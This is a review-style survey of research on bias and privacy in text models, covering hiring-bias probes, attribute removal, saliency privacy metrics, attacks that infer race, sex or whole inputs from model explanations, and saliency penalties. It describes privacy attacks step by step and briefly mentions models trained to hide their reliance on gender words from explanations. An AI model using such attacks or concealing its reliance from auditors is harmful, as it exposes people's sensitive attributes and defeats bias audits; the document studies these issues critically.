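Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias that doesn't appear in a model's hiring decisions. They built an "expertise" direction in the models' representations from the difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by self-declared beginners. They then gave three models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. Pushing the smallest model's representation along the expertise direction raised its hiring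 rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing the opposite way lowered it to 25%. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but Fuentes and Mueller report that expertise scores did. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss bias inside a model.

That conclusion needs care. A strong push along a direction can change decisions even if the much smaller natural differences between groups don't. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score isn't a reliable guide to what leads that model to accept a candidate. In a related experiment, users asked professional questions and stated their race or gender. The paper's text describes differences between racial groups in that experiment, but a chart caption reports no significant ones.

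Still, an auditor who finds that a model encodes race without seeming to use it could try more realistic prompts before concluding that the model ignores it. The open models that Karvonen and Marks tested had gaps of less than 2 points in a simple hiring task, and larger gaps appeared only when the prompt described a real company.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten language models before and after post-training, which adapts a model to human instructions and preferences. Post-training increased the models' preference for women and for Black candidates, and their penalty for disabled candidates. In one model, Olmo-3-32B, the researchers also measured how much the internal signal for each attribute contributed to the decision. At the last layer, post-training shifted this contribution by +0.27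 for gender, +0.44 for race and −0.08 for disability. These shifts match the changes in hiring decisions in direction but not fully in size, since across the ten models the preference for women grew more than the preference for Black candidates. The profiles stated the attributes openly, so the study doesn't test whether weak cues have the same effect.

An auditor may not be able to find a sensitive attribute in just a few parts of a model. Sparse autoencoders split a representation into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that steering a model along a race direction changed its mortgage decisions, but a sparse autoencoder revealed no feature for race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have had too few features (about 16,000) to separate it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found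 race and ethnicity spread over many features, including ones for geography, language and culture. A search for a single "race feature" could therefore find nothing even in a model that relies on race.

The distinction between encoding and use applies to individual features too. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares features that are active when a text mentions a demographic group with features that strongly affect the model's output. It switches off each set separately, because a feature in one set need not be in the other.

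### What the tests need and how they mislead

Unlike saliency, probing and removal require texts labelled with the attribute, and collecting these labels can be intrusive. For the gender and age data that Elazar and Goldberg used, annotators had looked up Twitter users' LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs. Karvonen and Marks avoided such searches by inventing people, which is easy for attributes that a name can signal but harder for age or dialect.

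Both tests also require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from their outputs, but could edit the internals of open models only. Occlusion and SHAP also work on closed models.

A probe may fail to detect an attribute because the probe is too weak. After 35 rounds of iterative projection, the linear probe of Ravfogel and colleagues predicted gender correctly 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network did so 85% of the time. Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern on chest X-rays. One removal method brought linear probes close to chance, while non-linear ones still scored between 0.83 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Removing what a linear probe can detect may be enough if only a linear layer follows. In the middle of a network, however, later layers can recover the attribute as the small neural network did. When Elazar and colleagues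 removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

If removing an attribute leaves the predictions unchanged, this is weak evidence that the model ignores it, unless a strong probe also fails to detect the attribute in the later layers. The model may also have used the attribute in an earlier layer. For example, removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final representation did not affect how accurately it guessed hidden words, but removing it from the middle layers reduced accuracy.

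A powerful probe can overstate how much information a model's representations contain about an attribute. Elazar and colleagues cite experiments in which probes did better than chance on meaningless labels because they could learn an arbitrary label for each word. Training the same probe on shuffled or invented labels shows how much of its success comes from the probe itself.

When removing an attribute changes the predictions, the removal may also have taken out information related to that attribute. Suppose a screener penalises only career gaps, and more women than men have them. The direction between the average representations of women and men then points partly towards career gaps, so removing it changes decisions that never depended on gender. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because they are no more related to career gaps than to anything else. Giving gender back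 to the screener is a better check, since gender alone doesn't reveal which applicants had a gap.

Some removal methods can make a classifier rely on the attribute they are meant to remove. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), classifiers that did not use an unwanted attribute came to use it during adversarial training. A developer who applies such a method should compare the classifier's predictions on matched texts before and after, because the adversary's failure to predict the attribute does not prove that the removal worked.

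## Comparisons of saliency with privacy leakage

Saliency scores don't require texts labelled with the sensitive attribute, so they could be easier to use than probing for checking how well a classifier hides gender. *Human-Imitating Metrics for Training and Evaluating Privacy Preserving Emotion Recognition Models* (Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2021) defines a saliency-based metric for this and compares it with how well an attacker could recover gender from the same models.

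### The emotion-privacy metric

Their classifiers read transcripts of speech and label each utterance as low, medium or high in valence, which is how negative or positive the emotion is. The training data, a collection called IEMOCAP, contains 10,039 utterances by ten actors, five women and five men. Besides an ordinary BERT classifier, the researchers trained three versions meant to hide the speaker's gender:

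- *Adversarial training*: the method that Elazar and Goldberg used, here with a gender classifier as the adversary.
- *Data augmentation*: the training data also include a copy of each sentence with the gendered pronouns swapped.
- *Bias fine-tuning*: the model first trains on improvised scenes in which women and men responded to the same prompts, so that the topic gives little away, and then on IEMOCAP.

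They also trained a control model to predict gender alongside emotion, which should make it leak more.

The emotion-privacy metric (EP) starts from a list of words that people associate with women or men. Some come from psychological tests of implicit associations. Others belong to categories that sociolinguists have linked to gender, such as hedges, politeness markers, profanity and first-person pronouns. The list therefore consists largely of possible proxies. For each utterance, integrated gradients gives the words that are salient for the ordinary model and for the version trained to hide gender. EP compares the two:

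EP = mean over utterances of (D − A) / G

D is the total absolute score of the listed words that only the ordinary model uses, A is the total for those that only the other model uses, and G is the ordinary model's total over all listed words.

Suppose the listed words "sorry" and "maybe" have scores of 0.4 and 0.2 in the ordinary model. The version trained to hide gender stops using "sorry", still uses "maybe", and starts using another listed word, "damn", with a score of 0.1. The dropped weight is 0.4, the added weight is 0.1 and the original total is 0.6, so EP is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.5. EP would be 1 if the model dropped both words and added none, and negative if it added more weight than it dropped.

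The paper is inconsistent about this calculation. Its text describes G as a number of words, which would make EP 0.15 in the example. Its introduction describes a different procedure with two weighted lists, one of gender-linked words and one of words the model has unlearned. A word on both lists adds the product of its two weights, a word on only one list subtracts its weight, and the sum is divided by the number of tokens. If every gender-linked word has a weight of 1 and the utterance has ten tokens, "sorry" adds 0.4 and the other two words subtract 1 each, giving a score of −0.16. The same model would then seem to have become worse at hiding gender. The published values reach 0.68, which best fits the version that uses total scores, since dividing by a number of words or tokens would usually give much smaller values.

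### EP and the recovery of gender

The researchers measured leakage as the unweighted average recall (UAR) of an attacker who predicts the speaker's gender. UAR averages the share of women and the share of men whom the attacker identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. For valence, which has three classes, guessing gives 0.33. They tested the models on IEMOCAP and on MuSE, a second collection of emotional speech that the models had not seen in training.

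| Model | EP | Gender UAR, IEMOCAP | Gender UAR, MuSE | Valence UAR, IEMOCAP | Valence UAR, MuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.648 | 0.577 |
| Data augmentation | 0.680 | 0.551 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.591 |
| Adversarial training | 0.653 | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.532 |
| Bias fine-tuning | 0.563 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.620 | 0.528 |
| Control, trained on gender | −0.210 | 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.517 |

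On IEMOCAP, the higher a model's EP, the less it leaked, and the correlation between EP and gender UAR is −0.99. On MuSE, the correlation is −0.93, but the two best models are in opposite orders by EP and by leakage. Each correlation rests on only four models, and the control was almost certain to come last. Even if EP were unrelated to leakage, ranking the other three models by EP would put them in the correct order one time in six.

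EP also doesn't measure the share of leakage a method removes. The augmented model has an EP of 0.68, which suggests that about two thirds of the gender-linked saliency is gone. But on MuSE, the attacker's gender UAR is 0.143 above guessing for the augmented model and 0.242 above guessing for the ordinary model, so the attacker kept 59% of its original advantage.

The mismatch arises partly because EP concerns what the classifier relies on, while the attacker tests what its representation encodes. If a classifier stopped using "sorry" to recognise emotion but still stored the word in its representation, EP would improve but the attacker would be just as accurate.

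The word list is another weak point because it records what people associate with women and men, which may not be how these ten actors differed. Jaiswal and Mower Provost suggest that adversarial training did better on MuSE because it can pick up patterns that contradict or are absent from demographic studies. If so, the word list also lacks those patterns, and EP can't measure their removal.

Some listed words are also good evidence of emotion. "Damn" is a reasonable sign that a speaker is unhappy, yet a model that stops using it gets a higher EP. In practice, the models with high EP lost little accuracy on IEMOCAP, and the adversarial one gained some. Repeating the calculation with neutral words would still help, because a model that bases its predictions on fewer words overall will drop many listed words too, and its EP will rise even if the change isn't specific to gender.

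Jaiswal and Mower Provost designed EP to match people's perception of privacy, and crowd workers who saw the explanations tended to prefer models with a high EP for privacy. Matching perception is a different goal from measuring what an attacker can recover.

### Training a model to raise EP

The researchers also used EP as a training objective. In one experiment, it replaced the adversary, so the model learned only to recognise valence and raise EP. In another, they trained the model with both EP and the adversary.

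| Training | Gender UAR, IEMOCAP | Gender UAR, MuSE | Valence UAR, IEMOCAP | Valence UAR, MuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary only | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.532 |
| EP only | 0.582 | 0.611 | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| Adversary and EP | 0.548 | 0.587 | 0.672 | 0.581 |

These results are stronger evidence than the ranking of four models because the researchers changed the saliency of the listed words and leakage fell. Compared with ordinary training, training with EP alone removed 61% of the attacker's advantage over guessing on IEMOCAP and 54% on MuSE. EP requires only the word list, so it could help developers who don't have the speaker gender labels that adversarial training requires. But once a model has been trained to raise EP, a high EP is no longer independent evidence that it hides gender, so the developer would need to test it with an attacker.

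Jaiswal (2023), in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*, revised the metric and tested it on models trained on three collections of speech. The new version gives each listed word a weight ω for the strength of its link to gender and adds up

ω × (1 − |s|)

over the words, where s is the word's saliency score. The total is highest when the model ignores all of them. The metric for a privacy method is the relative increase in this total over the ordinary model. Unlike EP, it gives a model credit for using a word less without dropping it altogether.

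Across the three training collections, the correlation between the revised metric and gender leakage was −0.95 when Jaiswal tested a model on the collection it was trained on and −0.89 on the others. Much of this correlation probably comes from the control models, which score about −0.2 and leak a lot, while every method for hiding gender scores above 0.5. The metric is less useful for choosing between those methods. Among models trained and tested on MuSE, the augmented one leaked less gender information than the adversarial one (0.51 versus 0.53) but scored lower on the metric (0.61 versus 0.67).

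The thesis also reports less encouraging results for training on the metric alone. When Jaiswal trained models on MuSE and tested them on IEMOCAP, the attacker's UAR was 0.67 for the ordinary model and 0.65 for the one trained with the metric. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.58, or to 0.55 when combined with versions of the metric for gender, age and race. So the metric seems more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

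### Finding the words that give an author away

EP needs a list because it explains a model that predicts emotion, so its scores don't show which words reveal gender. Explaining a model that predicts the author avoids this problem. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) describes an early tool of this kind, Anonymouth (2012), which identified the words and phrases that most revealed who wrote a text so that the author could change them by hand.

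*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) automates the process with SHAP. For each author, it finds the stylistic feature with the highest average SHAP value in a model that recognises authors by their style. It then prompts a language model to paraphrase the author's texts and change that feature. For one author, that feature was how often double quotation marks appeared. The paper personalises the method because the same general method hid some authors well and failed for others.

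Saliency explanations show what reveals an author to one particular model. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) notes that earlier methods for fooling one authorship classifier work poorly when the attacker uses another. An attacker can also adapt by training on disguised texts. In the 2022 deobfuscation study, classifiers trained this way came within 10% of the accuracy they would have had without the disguise, and a classifier built for one kind of disguise came within 5%. Parasurama and Sedoc's deletions of gendered words from CVs may also fail against a different or retrained classifier. A convincing test would train a new classifier on texts edited in the same way.

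### Inferring race and sex from explanations

Saliency scores can help an attacker as well as a writer. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether someone who sees only the scores can work out a person's race or sex. They used four tables of personal data, which concern income (Census), reoffending (COMPAS), law school grades (Law) and credit applications (Credit). They trained a neural network on each and explained its predictions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that average gradients over noisy inputs. The attack has four steps:

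1. The attacker obtains records of people whose race and sex are known.
2. The attacker submits these records to the model and collects the explanations.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict race or sex from the scores.
4. The attacker applies this classifier to the explanations of other people.

If the model receives sex as an input, the score for that input can reveal a person's sex. Suppose the table codes men as 1 and women as 0, 60% of the people are men, and the model adds 0.5 to its output for men. Duddu and Boutet used the average input as the baseline, which is 0.6 here. Integrated gradients multiplies the distance from the baseline by the slope, so every man has a score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 and every woman has a score of 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.3. Anyone who sees the sign of the score knows the person's sex. In a more complicated model, the scores vary from person to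 person, but the two groups may still be easy to tell apart.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers left race and sex out of both the training data and the inputs, so any leak had to come through proxies. The table shows F1 averaged over the four datasets and, for explanations, also over the four methods. The figures for predictions come from an earlier attack that used only the model's output.

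| Attribute in the model's input? | Race, from predictions | Race, from explanations | Sex, from predictions | Sex, from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| No | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations leak more than predictions, whether or not the sensitive attribute is an input. Their averages support this when the attribute is an input. The clearest example is race in the COMPAS data, where F1 rose from 0.69 with predictions to between 0.95 and 1.00 with explanations. When the attribute was left out, explanations leaked no more on average than predictions.

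High F1 scores can also be misleading here because one group is often much larger than the other. An attacker who ignores the explanations and assigns everyone to a group with share p finds all its members, and the precision is p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If 60% of the people in a table are of one sex, an attacker who assigns that sex to everyone gets an F1 of 0.75. In the credit data, with sex left out of the input, the attacks on explanations had a precision of about 0.6 and an F1 of 0.72 to 0.74, so they may have revealed nothing about individuals. The attack on DeepLIFT scores in the COMPAS data found all the members of the target group with a precision of 0.81. If 81% of the defendants belonged to that group, assigning everyone to it would give the same result.

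The researchers argue that the attack uses something the model has memorised, because race and sex have correlations close to zero with the other attributes. This argument is weak because several attributes combined can predict race or sex even if no single one does. A correlation close to zero also doesn't rule out a strong relationship between two variables. In the researchers' own COMPAS results, the correlation between race and the integrated gradients score for race was −0.01, yet the attack recovered race from that score alone with an F1 of 0.99.

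### What later work adds

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Most of them try to copy the model or to find out whose records were in its training data. Only four try to reconstruct a person's record or infer an attribute, and Duddu and Boutet's is one of these. The reviewers argue that the quantity to report is the extra leakage from the explanation:

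Δ = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone

The attacker's background knowledge and number of queries should be the same in both terms of the comparison. Tests of attribute inference should also compare the attacker's success with what the attacker could guess from group sizes and proxies. By these standards, the experiment without race and sex as inputs shows little.

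Other attacks in the review recover much more than one attribute. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP score of an input is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the model's weight for that input. Someone who knows the weight and the average can solve for xᵢ. If the weight for age is 2, the average age is 30 and the score is 10, the person is 35. Toma and Kikuchi, whose work the review covers, showed that exact scores from a linear model reveal the whole input in this way. Luo and colleagues attacked more complex models, including ones on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They first explained inputs of their own to learn how scores relate to inputs, then used this to estimate another customer's data from that customer's explanation.

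Both attacks work on people who were never in the training data. Explanations can also reveal whether a model was trained on someone's data. Shokri and colleagues (2021) found that this is possible because the scores in gradient-based explanations vary to a different degree for training records than for new ones. Oksuz and colleagues report that how much this reveals depends on the model and the data, including how closely the model has fitted its training records.

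The review found very little work on text. An explanation of a text usually shows the words next to their scores, and the words will often reveal more than the scores. The scores matter most when an organisation releases them, or a summary such as "career history: −0.75", without the text.

Even such a summary can reveal an attribute that it doesn't mention. The screener that penalises only career gaps gave applicants with a gap a SHAP score of −0.75 for the gap and 0 for gender. Since women in that example were four times as likely as men to have a gap, anyone who sees the −0.75 can guess that the applicant is a woman and be right 80% of the time. Several such scores together can make the guess almost certain. Low scores for identity terms therefore don't show that an explanation protects privacy. The test has to measure how much better an attacker can guess the attribute from all the scores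 the organisation plans to release than from the decision alone.

Hiding a model's explanations may not be enough to prevent privacy leakage, because attackers can build their own explanations from its predictions, or train a substitute model and explain that. Oksuz and colleagues also stress that different defences protect different people. Adding carefully measured noise during training protects people whose records are in the training data, but not a new applicant whose explanation an attacker obtains.

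### Private rewriting and the quality of explanations

To protect the person who wrote a text, one can change the text before a model ever sees it. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, tested how this affects saliency explanations. The rewriting programs they used rely on *differential privacy*, which limits how much an observer can learn about the original from the rewritten version. For any two original texts x and x′ and any rewritten text y,

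P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

The number ε is the privacy budget. With ε = 1, no original can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another to produce the text the observer sees. Larger budgets allow bigger differences and so give less privacy.

The comparison covered three programs that rewrite text to protect privacy. TEM replaces a text word by word and tends to choose words with similar meanings. Its privacy guarantee is stronger for similar words than for dissimilar ones. DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the text, choosing each token with some randomness. DP-BART turns the whole text into a list of numbers, adds noise, and turns the result back into text.

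Each program rewrote short movie reviews, news articles and Trustpilot customer reviews at three privacy budgets. The researchers then trained five text encoders on each version and explained their predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. They measured the faithfulness of the explanations with the ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Their main results combine accuracy and faithfulness in a single score:

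score = α × F + (1 − α) × E

F is the classifier's F1 and E is the average of the four faithfulness measures, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers report the score for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With α = 0.75, the score on the customer reviews rose from 0.66 for the original texts to 0.82 after DP-BART rewrote them with its largest privacy budget. The researchers conclude from such cases that private rewriting can sometimes improve explainability.

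A rise in the combined score can come entirely from accuracy, however. The published scores make it possible to separate the two parts, since

E = [3 × (score at α = 0.25) − (score at α = 0.75)] / 2

The table shows the faithfulness part calculated in this way, averaged over the encoders and explanation methods.

| Rewriting | News | Film reviews | Customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
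| TEM, ε = 1 per word | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| TEM, ε = 3 per word | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 118 per token | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 165 per token | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 per text | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,500 per text | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

On both kinds of reviews, faithfulness fell under every program and budget, including the middle budgets that the table omits. The customer reviews rewritten by DP-BART had a higher combined score only because the classifiers were more accurate. Faithfulness rose for the news articles with TEM's largest budget and with DP-Prompt. But at α = 0.25, the combined scores for the original articles had a standard deviation of 0.20 across encoders, compared with 0.03 or less for these rewritten articles. One encoder that trained badly on the original articles could have pulled down their average.

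The large drops under strict privacy are also hard to interpret because the classifiers themselves did badly with TEM at ε = 1. If a classifier is close to guessing, removing its most important words can't hurt the prediction much, so comprehensiveness is low even when the scores identify those words correctly.

The study doesn't show how much privacy the rewriting provided, because the researchers took the privacy budgets from earlier work and didn't test whether an attacker could still infer anything about the writers. The formal guarantee for DP-Prompt is very weak because, with ε = 118, one original can be about 10⁵¹ times as likely as another to produce a given token. Paraphrasing may still remove much of a writer's style in practice, but establishing that would require a test with an attacker.

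Rewriting also changes which words an audit can examine. If a program replaces "waitress" with "server" before a CV reaches the screener, the saliency scores describe how the screener treats "server". An auditor who has only the rewritten CVs would find fewer gendered words and lower reliance scores, even if the screener would still penalise any CV that contained "waitress".

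## Training experiments that lower saliency on identity terms

If saliency measures reliance, training a classifier to have low saliency on identity terms should make its predictions less biased. Several teams have tried this with toxic-comment and hate-speech classifiers. Jaiswal and Mower Provost took a similar approach when they trained emotion recognisers to raise EP.

### The saliency penalty

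A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when its predictions are wrong. These experiments add a penalty:

loss = task loss + α × saliency on identity terms

The penalty is usually the sum or mean of the squared or absolute saliency scores, so it doesn't matter whether a word counts for or against a class. The weight α sets how much accuracy training will give up to lower the scores.

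Suppose a toxicity classifier adds w to a comment's score whenever the comment contains "gay". In the training data the word appears mostly in insults, so w = 2 fits best, and the task loss is (w − 2)². With a penalty of αw², the total loss is lowest at

w = 2 / (1 + α)

This is 2 without a penalty, 1 if α = 1 and 0.2 if α = 9. A higher α makes the classifier rely less on "gay" in harmless comments, but also in comments where the word is part of an insult.

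The right weight depends on the scale of the scores, so weights from different studies aren't comparable. The studies below used values from 0.002 to a million.

### Early experiments

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised integrated gradients scores in a small neural network that recognised toxic Wikipedia comments. After ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, both probabilities were about 0.14.

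They tested the network on template sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", filled in with different identity terms. To compare the terms, they added up the differences in false positive rates (FPR):

FPED = Σ | FPR − FPRₜ |

where FPR is the rate for all sentences and FPRₜ the rate for sentences with the term t. The penalty reduced this sum from 2.77 to 0.01, and the same measure for false negatives from 3.51 to 0.11.

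The effect on real comments was much smaller. Among Wikipedia comments containing identity terms, the network wrongly flagged 0.8% instead of 1.1%, and it missed about as many toxic ones as before. With the penalty, F1 on all comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder also made the template results equal, but lowered F1 to 0.607.

Training with the penalty also seemed to change the network itself, not just its explanations. In the ordinary network, the words with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were mostly swear words. After training with the penalty, the closest was the padding token, which is only used to fill out short texts.

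Training took 30 minutes instead of one minute, or six minutes with a rougher approximation of integrated gradients. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their network ignores identity terms even when someone uses them as insults.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to avoid this problem with a different score, sampling and occlusion (SOC). To compute it, they replace the words around an identity term with words sampled from a language model, measure how much the classifier's output drops when the term is masked, and average the drop over several such contexts.

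Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score for "women" and another 3 if "hate" is next to it. In "I hate women", plain occlusion gives "women" a score of 4. If "hate" is next to "women" in one of every 20 sampled contexts, SOC gives "women" a score of 1 + 3/20 = 1.15. A penalty on SOC therefore mostly targets the 1 added for "women" by itself, while a penalty on plain occlusion also discourages the justified 3 added for the combination.

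Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalised saliency on 25 identity terms. They then ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles containing these terms. They assumed none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Hate speech found on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
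|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Raising the weight of the SOC penalty from 0.1 to 1 reduced false positives by another 7 points and lowered F1 by about 3 points. Even at the higher weight, the classifier found more hate speech than the one trained without identity terms and wrongly flagged about as few articles.

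The benefit was less certain on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. False positives on news articles fell from 7.7% to 4.6%, but the results varied widely between training runs. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*. The SOC penalty didn't help on Stormfront, where false positives were 8.1% without it and 9.1% with it. On Gab, SOC at the lower weight reduced false positives slightly, from 29.5% to 25.4%. Plain occlusion reduced them to 9.8%, but F1 fell from 60.1 to 56.5.

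The benefit showed up mainly on news articles, which fits a broader pattern. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models to focus on the words that people consider important. This made little difference on texts like the training data but sometimes helped a lot on other datasets.

### Which disparities fell

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with penalties based on several saliency methods. They left out DeepLIFT, DecompX and Kernel SHAP because training requires a score whose gradient with respect to the model's parameters is easy to compute.

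They chose the weight by a score that balances accuracy and fairness on a validation set:

balanced score = 2 × A × (100 − U) / (A + 100 − U)

A is the accuracy in percent and U is one of four measures of bias: individual unfairness, or the gap between groups in accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate. At an accuracy of 78% and a gap of 2 points, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 1.6 points of the gap, so reducing the gap doesn't improve the score if accuracy falls too much. Wang and colleagues think they got better results than an earlier study because they chose the weight by this score rather than by accuracy alone.

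However, the weight was chosen separately for each measure, so the best results on two measures may come from different classifiers. A developer who has to pick one classifier might not get both improvements.

The gap in false negative rates fell most consistently, across race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness also fell for race, and the accuracy gap fell for gender. The improvements highlighted for these two attributes do not include the false positive gap. For religion, the false negative, false positive and accuracy gaps all fell. Overall accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. Penalties on attention and on the L2 norm of gradient times input gave the most reliable balance between accuracy and fairness.

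The penalty used either the L1 or the L2 norm of each identity term's saliency scores. Integrated gradients took so much time and memory that the researchers used it only in the BERT experiments on race. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Penalty, L1 | Penalty, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| False positive gap | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
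| False negative gap | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Accuracy | 78.97 | 77.98 to 78.55 | 77.71 to 78.09 |

The penalty made the classifier miss toxic comments about Black and white people at more similar rates, but it more than tripled the gap between the two groups in how often the classifier flagged harmless comments. It also lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

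The accuracy gap is identical to the false positive gap under L1 and to the false negative gap under L2, which may be a copying error. The fall in individual unfairness is small, and part of it could come from chance variation in training, since another ordinary BERT model in the same paper had an individual unfairness of 3.17 on this task. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in the false positive gap to more than 3 points, because that other model's gap was only 0.50.

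Training on copies with swapped identity terms reduced individual unfairness for race much further, but it widened the false negative gap and raised the false positive gap from 0.50 to 5.88. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of bias matters most before choosing between the two methods.

Training can also combine a saliency penalty with copies of the texts that have their identity terms swapped, or with data balanced by group. Individual unfairness for race was 1.47 with a penalty on the L1 norm of gradient times input, 0.55 with swapped copies, and 0.001 with both. It was 4.50 with balanced data alone, and adding the L1 penalty reduced it to 0.012. With an L2 penalty alone it was 2.76, which fell only to 2.16 with balanced data but to 0.21 with swapped copies. Results for gender were similar.

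Wang and colleagues call these combined experiments preliminary and report only individual unfairness for them. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have an individual unfairness of 0, so values this close to 0 mean little without accuracy figures.

The penalty seems to work without a complete word list. Penalising only five pronouns reduced gender bias almost as much as penalising the full list, and preserved accuracy better.

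### When the score falls but the reliance remains

The main objection to these experiments is that training might change the explanation without changing what the classifier relies on. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a screener represents the pronoun in a CV by a number x, which is 1 for "she" and 0 for "he", and adds

3x² − 2x³

to the rejection score. The slope of this curve is 6x − 6x², which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. A penalty on the gradient would find nothing to reduce in any real CV, yet changing "he" to "she" raises the score by 1.

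In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show that this is a general weakness of such penalties. A penalty on local explanations acts only at the training examples, so the model can still depend on the unwanted feature elsewhere unless its output changes very smoothly. They recommend also training on examples in which that feature has been altered. In one test, they put a misleading cue next to images of handwritten digits and measured each model's accuracy on the digit it recognised worst. This accuracy was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46% with a gradient penalty, about 50% with altered images and about 95% with both the penalty and altered images. They worked with images, but swapping identity terms is a natural equivalent for text, which may be why swapping combined well with the penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

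An occlusion penalty is harder to satisfy this way because it compares the predictions for two actual texts. If removing "she" doesn't change a prediction and removing "he" from the same place doesn't either, then swapping them can't change it. But words like "she" and "maternity" can each score 0 when either is enough for a rejection, because removing one leaves the other. Wang and colleagues solved this problem for the words on their list by masking all of them at once during training. The classifier could still switch to an unlisted proxy, such as a hobby, and neither the penalty nor a swap of the listed words would reveal it.

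Attention can change a great deal while bias changes much less. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to pay attention to the words that people had marked as evidence of offensive or hateful language. Agreement between the highlighted words and the marked ones rose from 0.13 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers measured bias by the AUROC for telling toxic posts from normal ones:

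| Posts compared | Ordinary BERT | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and normal posts that both mention a group | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Normal posts that mention a group, toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Toxic posts that mention a group, normal posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |

Only the last result clearly improved, and the first got worse. This may be because the researchers trained just one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT, so the classifier could still get information about other words through the rest.

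Researchers have also deliberately trained models to show little weight on gender words while still depending on them.

### Testing a classifier after training on saliency

Wang and colleagues trained BERT with penalties on the saliency of race terms, then recalculated the fairness correlation for each method to check whether saliency could still be used to find biased predictions. Occlusion and most scores based on the L2 norm still tracked individual unfairness about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention tracked it much less well, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients, even in its L2 version, also got worse when the penalty used gradients.

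This partly answers the objection by showing that a saliency penalty doesn't make every explanation useless. However, the researchers tested classifiers trained to be fairer, not ones trained to hide their bias. The drop for attention is also ambiguous, because correlations tend to be lower when less unfairness remains to detect.

Comparing a classifier's average saliency before and after training can be misleading, even when the fairness correlation is high. If training cut every saliency score on identity terms by 90% without changing individual unfairness, the correlation would stay the same, but the classifier would look 90% less biased.

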